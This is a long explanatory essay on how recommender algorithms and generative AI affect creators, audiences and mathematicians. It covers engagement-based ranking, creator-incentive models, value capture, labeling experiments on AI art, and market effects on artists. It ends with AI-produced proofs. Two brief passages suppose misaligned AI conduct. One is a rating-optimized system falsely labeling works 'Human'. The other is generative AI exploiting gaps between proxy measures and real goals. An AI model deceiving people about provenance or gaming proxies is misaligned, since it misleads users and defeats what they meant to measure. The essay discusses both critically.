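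More recent work has compared feeds with users' broader values rather than their opinions of single tweets. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. The algorithm was more likely to show users posts that conflicted with their values than posts that agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to people replying to posts that annoy them, which the algorithm treats as a signal to show more.

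In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people choose which values their feed should favor. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the new order and the engagement order had an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, which means they agreed on the order of about 53% of pairs of posts, compared with the 50% expected from two random orders. Choosing by values therefore greatly changes what people see, though tau doesn't measure whether they are better off.

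The largest field experiment had less dramatic results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate or thoughtful posts up and insults down, and another added news from a politically varied list of sources.

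On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X casts doubt on the assumption that platforms already get as much engagement as they can. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the two groups whose feeds gained news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

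These studies make a good case that engagement is a biased measure of what readers want, and that a platform could move away from it without losing much business. They provide almost no evidence about the people who make the content. The researchers didn't ask users whether they cared who had made a post or how, so a feed that followed every answer could still replace people's work with AI-generated content. And since the new rankings appeared in only a few thousand browsers, people who post for a living had no reason to change what they posted. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure how new rankings would affect creators, and suspect that this effect would be larger than the ones they measured.

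### What creators make when ranking decides who sees it

Suppose that 80 of 100 users want pop songs and 20 want sea shanties, and that creators who make the same kind of song share its audience equally. If there are two creators, both will make pop songs, because half of 80 is more than all of 20. A third creator will do the same. With four, each pop creator gets 20 users, the same as a lone shanty singer would get. Only a fifth creator has a clear reason to make shanties instead. Until then, the 20 users who want shanties get nothing they want, even though every creator has responded sensibly to the size of the audience.

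In what Hron and colleagues call an exposure game, creators choose what to make and the algorithm distributes users' attention among them. A combination of choices is stable if no creator could gain by changing theirs alone. Hron and colleagues found that technical details of the algorithm that engineers might think harmless affect which combinations are stable. They suggest that platforms work out what an algorithm would reward before releasing it.

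Production costs matter as well. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe each piece of content by how well it does on several dimensions, and let creators weigh the audience they would win against the cost of making it. In a version with two audiences who want entirely different things, content with quality $a$ for one and $b$ for the other could cost

$$c(a, b) = (a^2 + b^2)^{\beta/2}$$

A specialist needs 1 unit of effort to reach quality 1 for a single audience, whatever $\beta$ is. A generalist needs $2^{\beta/2}$ units to reach quality 1 for both audiences. If $\beta = 1$, that is about 1.4, which is less than the 2 units two specialists would need in total. If $\beta = 4$, it is 4, twice the specialists' total. So creators tend to specialize when being good at everything takes a lot of effort, and to make similar, broadly appealing things when it takes little. A tool that lets anyone produce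 decent work in any style may therefore reduce variety, because it makes it easier to be a generalist.

Yao and colleagues consider what happens when generative AI joins the competition. They use a contest model, in which each competitor's share of the prize depends on their share of the total effort. A small invented example shows how it works. Two musicians compete for 100 listeners, effort costs each of them the equivalent of one listener per unit, and a generator contributes an amount $g$ that costs them nothing to face except lost listeners. The first musician's payoff is

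$$100 \times \frac{x_1}{x_1 + x_2 + g} - x_1$$

Without the generator, each musician does best with 25 units of effort, which wins 50 listeners and gives a payoff of 25. If $g = 50$, each puts in only about 15 units, wins 19 listeners and gets a payoff below 4. If $g = 100$, neither has any reason to make music for this audience.

The result is different if the generator can only be as good as the human music it learns from. Suppose it always contributes three times as much as the two musicians combined, and neither musician considers their own influence on it. Then each puts in about 11 units and earns a small profit. They never give up completely, because the generator weakens whenever they cut back. Yao and colleagues likewise find that people and generative AI can coexist stably. But in the strict substitution case, where the generator needs no new human recordings, $g$ can reach 100.

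The creators in all these models care only about their audience and their costs. Many real musicians would keep making music for 10 listeners, and some for none. The models are therefore most informative about people who need an audience to earn a living, and about what those people choose to post.

Some evidence suggests that real creators adapt, but not enough to support the models. Two weeks after X's August release, Houghton (2026) explained to musicians in *X Opens Algorithm* how "native video, reply loops, and link penalties" affect the promotion of their music. This shows demand for such advice, but not that musicians followed it or that their music changed.

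X's own behavior is better evidence. Mick reports that in November X added labels for posts that appear to push people to reply, share or click. By X's description, a post with the reply label earns no points for expected replies. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because the setting isn't in the public code. Still, X probably wouldn't have built it unless many people were posting just to get replies. X also has labels for spam replies, including one for "llm slop". Stray and colleagues note that earlier research has observed creators changing their behavior in response to algorithms.

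Platforms usually test a new ranking on a random sample of viewers, so each creator's audience mixes people who see the old ranking with people who see the new one. The creator then has little reason to change their work, and the test doesn't measure how creators would respond if their whole audience had the new ranking. To learn how large the effect is, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, such as everyone who makes or listens to folk music in one country, and wait long enough for people to write different songs.

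### When the number becomes the aim

A musician who posts more videos because the algorithm favors them may still know what music they would rather make. Nguyen, the philosopher who distinguished process arts from object arts, worries about a deeper change that he calls *value capture*. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical version of them, and comes to use that version in their own thinking.

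A fiddler might start posting tunes to share them with other players. The app displays play counts, so the fiddler notices which tunes get more plays. At first the counts are only information about the audience. Later the fiddler learns tunes because they will do well, drops a slow air that got 90 plays, and feels that a week with low counts was a bad week for music. Nobody has forced or deceived the fiddler, and no income is at stake. The fiddler's priorities shift because the counts come in every morning and are clearer than whether the playing has improved.

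In MacIntyre's terms, an external good has replaced an internal one. A merely ambitious fiddler can tell the two goods apart and trade one off against the other, but the captured fiddler no longer has the standard needed to judge what is lost in the trade.

Adopting a number is not always a case of capture. Someone who wants to get fit may need a step count to get started, and a writer may have no better way than a metric to find out that readers are bored. A simple shared measure also lets people compare results. Whether the fiddler's change is a loss depends partly on how the fiddler would judge it on reflection. Some people in that position would say they had discovered that they like to entertain. A useful test is whether they still want to play the slow air when nobody is counting. The idea of capture is a philosopher's account of how values can change and does not measure how often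 they do.

Capture creates a problem for value learning that more data can't solve. A system that observed the captured fiddler would see them consistently choose tunes based on how many plays the tunes get, and might well conclude that the fiddler values plays. That would be true of the fiddler now, but if the system then helped them get more plays, it would strengthen the change that a metric like its own had caused. A record from before the fiddler saw the numbers would be better evidence of why they played, but always preferring the earlier record would mean never accepting that someone had learned a new value from an audience. The designers would have to decide which changes in a person's values count as their own.

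### Ranking that keeps creators in business

Schmer-Galunder retells a story from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* about optimizing a measure while neglecting what it depends on. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began planting timber trees at regular intervals and clearing the undergrowth. Timber production increased, and other countries copied the method. But the undergrowth had fed the soil and sheltered the animals, and generations later the forests began to die, so clearing it was a mistake even for foresters who cared only about timber.

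A recommender optimized only for its users can make the same mistake with creators. Suppose 80 of 100 users prefer a popular creator and 20 prefer a niche one. Each user gets a value of 1 per period from their favorite, and the niche creator quits if fewer than 30 people watch. A recommender that maximizes immediate value sends everyone to their favorite, for a total of 100 in the first period. The niche creator gets only 20 viewers and leaves. From then on, the 20 fans watch the popular creator and get 0.2 each, so the total falls to $80 + 20 \times 0.2 = 84$ per period.

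A far-sighted recommender sends 10 of the popular creator's fans to the niche creator instead. Suppose they enjoy it almost as much, at 0.9 each. The niche creator now has 30 viewers and stays, and every period is worth $90 + 10 \times 0.9 = 99$. Over ten periods:

$$\text{short-sighted: } 100 + 9 \times 84 = 856 \qquad\qquad \text{far-sighted: } 10 \times 99 = 990$$

The far-sighted policy is one point behind after the first period and 14 ahead after the second. It is also worth using if the platform doesn't know when creators quit. Over ten periods, moving the ten users loses 10 points if the niche creator would have stayed with 20 viewers anyway, and gains 134 if the move keeps the creator from quitting. The move is therefore worth making if there is more than about a 7% chance that it will prevent the creator from quitting.

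Some users have to lose value, though. Even if the ten moved users got nothing from the niche creator, each period would be worth 90, and the total of 900 would still beat 856, so moving them would still score higher on an objective that only adds up value. The platform could spread the loss by rotating which users it moves. If each of the popular creator's 80 fans watched the niche creator one period in eight, each would lose an average of 0.0125 per period, which nobody would notice.

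Mladenov and colleagues studied this kind of problem, in which creators leave unless enough users reach them, and looked for the recommendations that give users the most over the long run. In their simulations, always matching each user to the best available creator did poorly. Zhan and colleagues gave their recommender credit for creators' satisfaction as well as users', based on how much each recommendation improves the creator's situation. One more listener may persuade a beginner with nine to continue but hardly matters to someone with a million, so this approach can favor people for whom exposure makes a difference. They also tested it in simulation, which can show that an objective works as intended if creators behave as assumed, but the results depend heavily on the assumptions about why people quit.

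X already does something similar on a small scale. As of August, it could lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers toward the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed, if fewer than 1,000 people had seen the post. According to Mick, a similar push now covers new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers. This gives newcomers a chance and gives X information about posts its model can't yet evaluate, so it would make sense even for a company with no interest in newcomers.

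If the recommender can also use a generator whose content is worth 1.0 to every user, showing that content to everyone is worth 100 per period, or 1,000 over ten periods. Keeping both creators is worth 990, because ten people have to watch something they like a little less, so the far-sighted objective drops the niche creator. Keeping the popular creator for the 80 fans and showing generated content to the rest is also worth 100 per period, which ties with showing generated content to everyone. But if the popular creator costs more than the generator, for example through a share of advertising revenue, the objective drops that creator too. Looking ahead protected the creators only because users would have missed them, so the ranking algorithm applies the supply claim.

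Zhan and colleagues' approach does better here, because an objective that gives creators' satisfaction its own weight can prefer 99 points and two satisfied creators to 100 points and none. But much depends on what counts as a creator. If the system counts each account as one, a person could open 500 accounts, fill them with generated songs and get credit for 500 satisfied creators. A service could respond by keeping generated tracks out of its recommendations, as Deezer does. Measuring creators' satisfaction by the size of their audience is also a problem, because it would reward a platform for giving the fiddler more plays, whether or not the fiddler still enjoyed playing.

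### Whether anyone can measure it

Some people who build recommenders find this discussion frustrating because nobody can tell them how to measure whether a recommender is aligned with what people want. Users surely prefer their current recommendations to a random selection, so in that sense the systems already work. Very few users rate what they watch, and most ignore the settings for changing their feeds. If a service followed users' stated preferences and more users canceled, it would be hard to say whether it had served them better or worse. A subscription service earns money by keeping people willing to pay, which seems a fair test of whether they value it.

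Engineers do need some measure to tell whether a change was an improvement, and they can't yet test whether a system respects musicianship. But beating a random selection is a very low standard. A better one is whether people are better off with the recommender than without it, and some turn recommendations off because they don't think they are. Subscriptions are also weak evidence about how creators are doing, since listeners could pay the same monthly fee even if every musician on the service were unhappy.

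Measuring engagement also requires a value judgment, so engagement isn't a neutral default for people who can't agree on a measure. Whoever set X's August weights decided that an expected reply should count ten times as much as an expected like. No experiment on engagement could have settled that ratio, because the weights define what counts as good engagement. Choosing different weights for other reasons would be no less scientific.

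Researchers have also measured several things that are supposedly hard to measure. Milli and colleagues asked people about individual tweets, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared feeds with chosen values, and Stray and colleagues tracked attitudes for months. These measures don't agree. For instance, a platform that measured only polarization would have missed that some of the new rankings made people's experience worse.

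The complaint that people don't use settings may weaken as software makes settings easier to use. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, present MySky, a tool that lets users of the social network Bluesky see how their feed works and change it. MySky came out in September 2026, and the people who have tried it were probably already willing to open a settings page.

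Measures of how recommenders affect makers are less developed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) lists values for recommenders, including self-expression, belonging, labor and tradition, and names creators among the people these systems affect. Its open problems include controls that people actually use and better measurements. A music service could start by asking musicians once a year whether they play more or less than before, whether they play with other people, and whether they choose their own material. It could then compare the answers between communities where it ranks music differently.

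Those answers would be proxies too, and a platform that trained its ranking to improve them would soon learn how to get musicians to give the desired answers. This is a reason to use the answers first for occasional checks on a ranking, and to be slow to add them to the formula. Similarly, the town council could check on its choir by going to the hall on a Thursday and asking the singers.

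## Generated images and music: audiences and artists

X's ranking formula has no term for how a post was made. If audiences don't care about that, they lose nothing from the omission. Psychologists can test whether people care by showing them the same work and telling some that a person made it and others that an AI did.

### One work under two labels

When raters compare two responses from the same chatbot, the value they put on the making, $m$, cancels out. A labeling experiment makes the quality, $q$, cancel out instead:

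$$[q + m(\text{human})] - [q + m(\text{AI})] = m(\text{human}) - m(\text{AI})$$

The work is the same under both labels, so any difference in ratings comes from what people believe about its making.

Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, played eight short piano clips to 300 American adults. Human composers wrote four of the clips, and a music generator produced the other four in imitation. Each listener heard both kinds under both labels. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the clips labeled "Human" and 50% of those labeled "AI", regardless of the clips' actual source. The AI label also lowered their ratings of how engaging the story was by 0.19 points on a six-point scale, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Two smaller experiments with longer cover stories found differences in the same direction, but most of their results were not statistically significant.

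*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) pooled the results of many such experiments on visual art. Knowing that AI was involved had a moderate negative effect on how meaningful people found a work, and a small negative effect on their emotional response and even their perception of basic features such as color. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was larger among older people, and larger online than in laboratories or galleries. The results varied so much that de Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people look at art. Artists typically use AI as a material to work with, but many of the experiments presented it as an autonomous artist, which may make people think of machines replacing humans.

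The results for music conflict more. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. In one, 120 people liked the same piano recording less when they thought an autonomous AI piano had performed it. In another, 64 people heard AI-generated pop songs with randomly assigned labels. The AI label raised their ratings of positive emotion and made no difference to most other ratings. Five experiments by Shank and colleagues found a clear AI penalty for classical or human-sounding music but little or none for some electronic music, perhaps because people already expect machines in that genre. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues suggest in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that studies also disagree because some ask people to compare works and others ask them to judge each work alone.

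People's beliefs about creativity also matter. PsyPost (2023) describes an experiment in which participants saw two AI-made paintings and felt less awe at the one labeled as AI-made. The whole difference came from participants who thought of creativity as uniquely human.

Audiences cared about how people made things long before image generators existed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, cite older research in which people valued the effort behind a work and its authentic connection to a maker. An AI label suggests that a work lacks both, so most labeling experiments don't show which one people miss. Researchers could separate the two by telling some participants that a musician had spent three months directing the AI.

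### Without a label

Chen and colleagues also analyzed what people like when they aren't told who made it. In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. Half of the 11,123 participants got no more than 60% right. Six of the ten pictures most often named as favorites were AI-generated. Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favorite, and 80% of those believed a human had made it. The blog's author had left out AI images with obvious defects, and the blog's readers are not typical of the public. But the AI images came from 2024 generators, and newer ones probably do better.

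People said that a human had made their favorite picture 76.6% of the time, while other respondents said so about the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. People may like a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may reason that a person must have made a picture they love. The data fit either explanation or both.

Chen and colleagues then reanalyzed an experiment with poems in which one group saw no author's name. These 230 people rated five poems by ChatGPT 3.5 at 5.30 out of 7 on average, and five by human poets, including Shakespeare and Dickinson, at 4.18. In other groups, people rated poems 0.81 points higher when the experimenters named a poet as the author than when they named an AI program. If these effects simply add up, honest labels would cut the AI poems' lead from 1.12 points to about 0.3:

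$$(5.30 - 4.18) - 0.81 = 0.31$$

So readers can rate poems much lower when told an AI wrote them and still prefer the AI's poems. That preference is weak evidence about which poems were better, because Chaucer and T. S. Eliot are hard to enjoy on a first reading. The poets' fame may also partly explain the label's effect.

Blind tests of music have had similar results. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) asked 71 people with musical training who had composed each of 18 short melodies, and their answers were only very weakly related to the truth. He and Sun describe a study in which 101 listeners had trouble telling AI-generated Japanese pop from human-made songs but still judged the human-made songs more emotionally intense.

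### Sympathy under two labels

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. AI had written all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to a person. Participants found those replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected AI had helped with it.

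According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, labeling a reply as AI or human made almost no difference when the reply expressed understanding of the person's feelings, but it mattered when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern. Many participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI reply at once. Some chose to wait even when the human would only read what they had written and not reply, so they cared about having a human reader.

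Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between truthfully labeled human and AI replies. In three of their four studies, participants imagined painful situations, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, and in some cases happy ones, then took a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, they asked for replies about their own lives. Participants chose human replies more often, but rated AI replies higher and thought more effort had gone into them. People rated AI replies only after choosing them, so those ratings come disproportionately from people who don't mind AI.

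A system that learned only from those ratings would send everyone AI-written sympathy, while one that learned from the choices would find them a person. The ratings are mostly about the message. Because the choices also depend on who is listening, they seem to be better evidence for deciding whether a person or a machine should reply.

### Whether the making should matter

Labeling experiments show that people's beliefs about how something came about affect their judgment of it, but not whether they should. Some of the effect is surely a mistake, since a painting doesn't become less colorful when a viewer learns that AI made it. But other judgments depend on facts about the maker. "I'm so sorry, I've been thinking about you all day" is false if nobody has been thinking about the recipient, however well it reads. Rubin and colleagues' participants seem to have made roughly this distinction,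 because they discounted an AI's expressions of care but hardly discounted its expressions of understanding.

Music falls somewhere between these cases. Wu and Holmes found that listeners sensed less intention to communicate in pieces labeled as AI-made, which may be why they imagined fewer stories. The label gives listeners relevant information if part of their enjoyment comes from working out what somebody meant by the music, but it's a distraction if they only want pleasant sounds. De Rooij compares resistance to AI art with early anxiety about photography and thinks the resistance may also fade. If AI labels affect people less in twenty years, that would show that people had changed their minds, but not whether they had overcome a prejudice or forgotten something worth caring about.

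The experiments also vary only what people believe about how a work was made. A system optimized only for high ratings could therefore label everything "Human". The owners of Bob Dylan's machine-signed books were presumably happy with their copies until they compared signatures. A system that respects what such people want has to label works truthfully, even when a false label would please them more.

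### What happened to the sellers

The best evidence on markets comes from a large library of stock images, which businesses and journalists use to illustrate their pages. In December 2022, it announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labeled them, but not in certain markets, such as those for images of branded products. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, compares how the open and closed markets changed. Subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affected the whole library equally, which leaves these estimates of what AI did:

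| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

Dividing these estimates gives a rough idea of how the artists who still made images without AI were doing. Sales per artist hardly changed, because sales and artists fell by about the same proportion. Production per artist rose by about a fifth ($0.85 / 0.71 \approx 1.20$), so they were making more images for about the same number of sales. The remaining artists' own sales may even have fallen, since the estimates suggest that mainly the weaker artists left. Some of the missing 29% may also have switched to AI rather than quit.

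*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that production fell by about 11% in the six months between the policy's announcement and its implementation. Those artists were apparently reacting to what they expected, or to how they felt about the policy. Fewer human artists left the markets for pictures of people, where sellers need a signed release from anyone recognizable. This rule may give photographers some protection, though nobody designed it to do so.

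Buyers probably gained overall. They bought far more images, of higher estimated quality, and the 2025 version found that variety rose by 28% to 35%. The newer analysis is less encouraging because AI-generated images cluster closely, which may limit their value. The library charges the same price for every image, so the study can't show whether AI would lower prices. Goldberg and Lam don't weigh buyers' gains against artists' losses.

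Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site where people post anime and manga art, many of them without selling it. In October 2022, a generator called NovelAI became good at this style, though it handled single illustrations much better than comics, where a character has to look the same in every panel. By November, 22% of new illustration posts were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics. Using comic artists as the comparison group, Kim and colleagues found that illustrators who didn't use AI posted 10.1% less, and those among them who linked to a commercial page posted 14.3% less. The decline was larger for people who drew characters from series for which AI users had posted many pictures, so direct competition was at least part of the cause.

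Evidence from freelance platforms is older and weaker. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Demirci and colleagues that found a significant drop in job postings for writing and image creation after ChatGPT and image generators appeared. Goldberg and Lam point out that such studies compare conditions before and after the tools arrived, and other things changed at the same time. Still, when Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 professional visual artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), the artists widely reported more stress and fewer job opportunities. Most were strongly opposed to using generative AI, and some were under pressure from clients or bosses to use it.

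Some artists do gain from AI tools. Goldberg and Lam cite a study by Zhou and Lee in which artists who adopted the tools produced more work of higher quality. *Expertise elevates AI usage* compared professional artists with laypeople and found that training helps people use image generators well. But on Pixiv, fewer than 0.5% of established creators adopted AI as a main tool, so most of the gains there probably went to newcomers. An increase in the total number of artists can therefore hide large losses among established ones.

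These results may not carry over to other kinds of work. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) finds that the large number of new AI-written books reduced sales of human-written ones, though readers may benefit from lower prices and more choice. In music, the effect probably depends on the use. Someone who needs thirty seconds of guitar for an advertisement is much like a buyer of stock images, while a fan follows a particular musician. Even so, the Velvet Sundown, a band whose music and album art were AI-generated, had over a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025, according to Wu and Holmes.

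### Income, skill and company

An illustrator who loses an audience can lose income, the chance to get better at drawing, and contact with people who respond to the drawings. A single policy may not help with all three. For instance, payments from AI companies for training data would replace some income but wouldn't provide practice or that contact.

Market data are the best evidence of lost income, though they are imperfect. Goldberg measures sales on one platform, and an artist may earn more or less elsewhere. Kim and colleagues measure posts and bookmarks, not earnings. Many Pixiv illustrators sell subscriptions or take commissions, so losing viewers probably costs them money, but the data don't show how much.

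The average quality of images made without AI rose slightly in the stock library, apparently because weaker artists left. Some weak artists are beginners who would have become good, so average quality can rise even as fewer people become skilled. The Pixiv results are somewhat reassuring because the decline was disproportionately large among the 1% who posted most, and most beginners are probably not in that group. To measure the loss of skill directly, researchers would have to follow individuals, for example by comparing how much people improved between their tenth and hundredth drawings before and after 2022.

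We can learn almost nothing about the loss of companionship from a stock library, because its buyers rarely have reason to talk to the photographers. We can learn more from Pixiv, where illustrations received fewer bookmarks after NovelAI's launch. Kim and colleagues note that bookmarks and kind comments encourage people even when they bring in no money. But we can't tell from a count of bookmarks which came from friends and which from strangers.

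The most exposed illustrators also began to avoid the tags that AI users favored and draw characters from more series. Kim and colleagues interpret the wider range of series as a way to spread risk, which makes sense for illustrators protecting their income. But an illustrator who turned to other series after years of drawing only Pokémon characters might also drift away from the other people who drew them. In the data, this would count as a successful adaptation. Kim and colleagues suggest showing human and AI-generated work on separate pages, which could help with attention as well as income.

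### Whether making music is a burden

Losing the chance to make music matters less if people don't enjoy making it. The chief executive of Suno, the song generator, said that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music. *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable* (Wang, 2025) quotes and responds to this remark. Wang, who teaches music and computer science at Stanford, once planned to build the world's most advanced automatic composer but gave up the idea after a guitarist at a party asked what the point was.

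Wang accepts that the remark is partly true, since musicians spend far more time in practice rooms than on stage. But hikers put up with blisters, and gamers choose very difficult games, because the difficulty is part of what makes these activities fulfilling. Wang compares generating a song from a prompt to sitting on the couch and giving directions while someone else plays a video game. Wang also argues that people find out what they want to say while making something, so skipping the work changes the result.

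The Suno executive and Wang may both be right about the facts, because the executive is talking about individual hours and Wang about the activity as a whole. Suppose a fiddler spends nine hours a week practicing, each worth −1 in enjoyment, and one hour playing with friends, worth 5. The total is −4, yet the fiddler may sincerely say that music is the best part of the week. A system that added up enjoyment hour by hour would eliminate the practice, and soon the fiddler would no longer play with friends either. So even if most people dislike most of the time they spend making music, it doesn't follow that they would be better off without it.

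Wang's examples, however, come from people who kept going. Many others quit piano lessons at ten and never missed them. For them, a song generator replaces nothing, and it may let them give a friend a birthday song they could never have written. Wang says there should be room for such uses, but fears that companies like Suno will turn people who might have become musicians into consumers. Whether that happens depends on how many people would otherwise have learned an instrument, and neither side offers figures.

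The idea that making art is a burden also gets more publicity than the objections to it. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) analyzed 188 online articles and 19 companies' product descriptions, and found that they favored the artifact over the process and efficiency over exploration. Most of the views came from journalists and technology companies, and artists tended to disagree when they were included. The idea may still be true, but an AI system shouldn't treat its frequent repetition as evidence that musicians agree. A better test would be to give amateur musicians free access to a music generator for a year and count how many still played at the end.

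### Alignment with people's taste

Helliwell (2024) argues in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* that AI can be misaligned with people's aesthetic values as well as their moral ones, because the alignment problem as usually stated covers all human values. Helliwell uses examples from computer vision to show how misalignment might arise in art, but also argues that people shouldn't want AI to be fully aligned with their aesthetic values.

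The poetry experiment suggests one difficulty with full alignment. Readers scored the same poems differently depending on who they believed had written them, so a designer would have to decide whether an AI should match their blind taste or their informed taste. Informed taste seems the better choice when people are responding to something real, such as a poet's intention, but not when a label merely makes colors look dull.

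Taste also changes, often because artists make things that audiences don't like yet. A generator that perfectly matched a town's current taste in carols would never produce a carol that changed that taste. This is a good reason to let an AI make strange music, but it doesn't justify ignoring what happens to the singers. Their income, skills and friendships are not matters of taste, so an argument for looser alignment in aesthetics does not apply to them.

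## AI proofs and the purpose of mathematics

It's easier to tell whether a machine's proof can fully replace a human one than whether a generated carol can replace a choir's, because listeners can disagree about whether the carol is as good. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check every step of an argument written in a formal language, and a proof passes or fails no matter who wrote it. Mathematicians can therefore agree that a machine has solved a problem and still disagree about what they have gained from the proof.

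On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all* that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it. On October 6, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems, as Hadari and Koberda (2026) recount in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. They also describe the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with the AI model Claude and announced on November 20, along with some 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Mathematicians then had a public reason to accept the theorem, but they still had to work out which ideas made the proof succeed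 and where else those ideas might lead.

### Two declarations

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao was not a longtime critic of the industry. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

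The medalists' main complaint would apply even if every AI proof were correct. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and put into textbooks. So the medalists regard solved problems as a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight" and fear AI companies will pursue the proxy at the expense of the goal. They call students and ideas the profession's most precious resources. Supervisors often suggest a problem mainly so that a student will develop skills by working on it, an example of the formative function of work. Ideas spread through talks, conversations and careful writing, and the medalists think AI-conceived ideas "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

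Klainerman, who works on the stability of black holes, uses Abel and Galois to illustrate the difference between solving a problem and understanding it. Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve polynomial equations of degree five or higher. Galois later explained why, by relating the solvability of an equation to the symmetries of its roots. The proof checker Lean would accept both, but mathematicians have mostly forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra.

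But the example also shows that wanting more understanding in mathematics can mean wanting more texts like Galois's or more people who grasp them. Galois's insight is partly on the page, so a machine could in principle write something like it. Klainerman doubts that AI can invent such concepts, though Hadari and Koberda found unexpected conceptual connections in many of the October manuscripts. The medalists' concern for students makes sense only if people's understanding matters too.

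The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) came out three months earlier, on June 2, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It treats understanding as one of several values, along with the certainty that proofs provide, authors who take responsibility for their results, and arguments that anyone can check. Many of the concerns it raises are about AI making the artifacts worse, through plausible but wrong arguments, missing citations and results that companies announce by press release. The September declaration would still apply if better AI and better conduct fixed these problems, as they could for many of them.

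The medalists say that the companies, the profession and society must act urgently, but mostly don't say how. The Leiden Declaration is far more specific about remedies. Its recommendations include disclosing the use of AI tools, reserving authorship for humans, and supporting public laboratories independent of industry. It also suggests that mathematical organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in automated proofs.

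### Why the goals come apart

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, had worked out the reasoning behind the medalists' complaint in August. He assumes that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research tasks, and asks what mathematicians want from research if so. A controlled test he describes supports this assumption. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, and expert referees passed at least one AI solution to seven of them. The systems were publicly available in May, and the cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

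Tao lists several goals of mathematics, such as solving problems, developing theories, training the next generation and creating works of lasting beauty. Progress toward one goal used to bring progress toward the others. A hard problem led to a new technique, researchers took it up and taught it to students, someone wrote a textbook, and the theory turned out to be useful elsewhere. A hiring committee that rewarded solved problems therefore mostly promoted the other goals too.

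This works less well once people optimize for the count. Tao appeals to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and gives two reasons why AI makes this especially likely. Generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at finding gaps between a measure and what people meant to measure. AI companies also profit from achievements they can demonstrate and quote, which tend to be the same ones mathematicians have used as proxies. Formal verification weakens the first reason, since a proof that merely looks right will fail in Lean, but a proof can pass without anyone understanding it.

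A small invented example shows what the divergence depends on. Suppose a mathematician has 1,000 hours a year for research. Solving a problem unaided takes 250 hours and adds one unit to the mathematician's understanding. Solving one with AI takes 10 hours and adds $u$ units. A year's work then adds

$$\text{unaided: } \frac{1000}{250} \times 1 = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{with AI: } \frac{1000}{10} \times u = 100u$$

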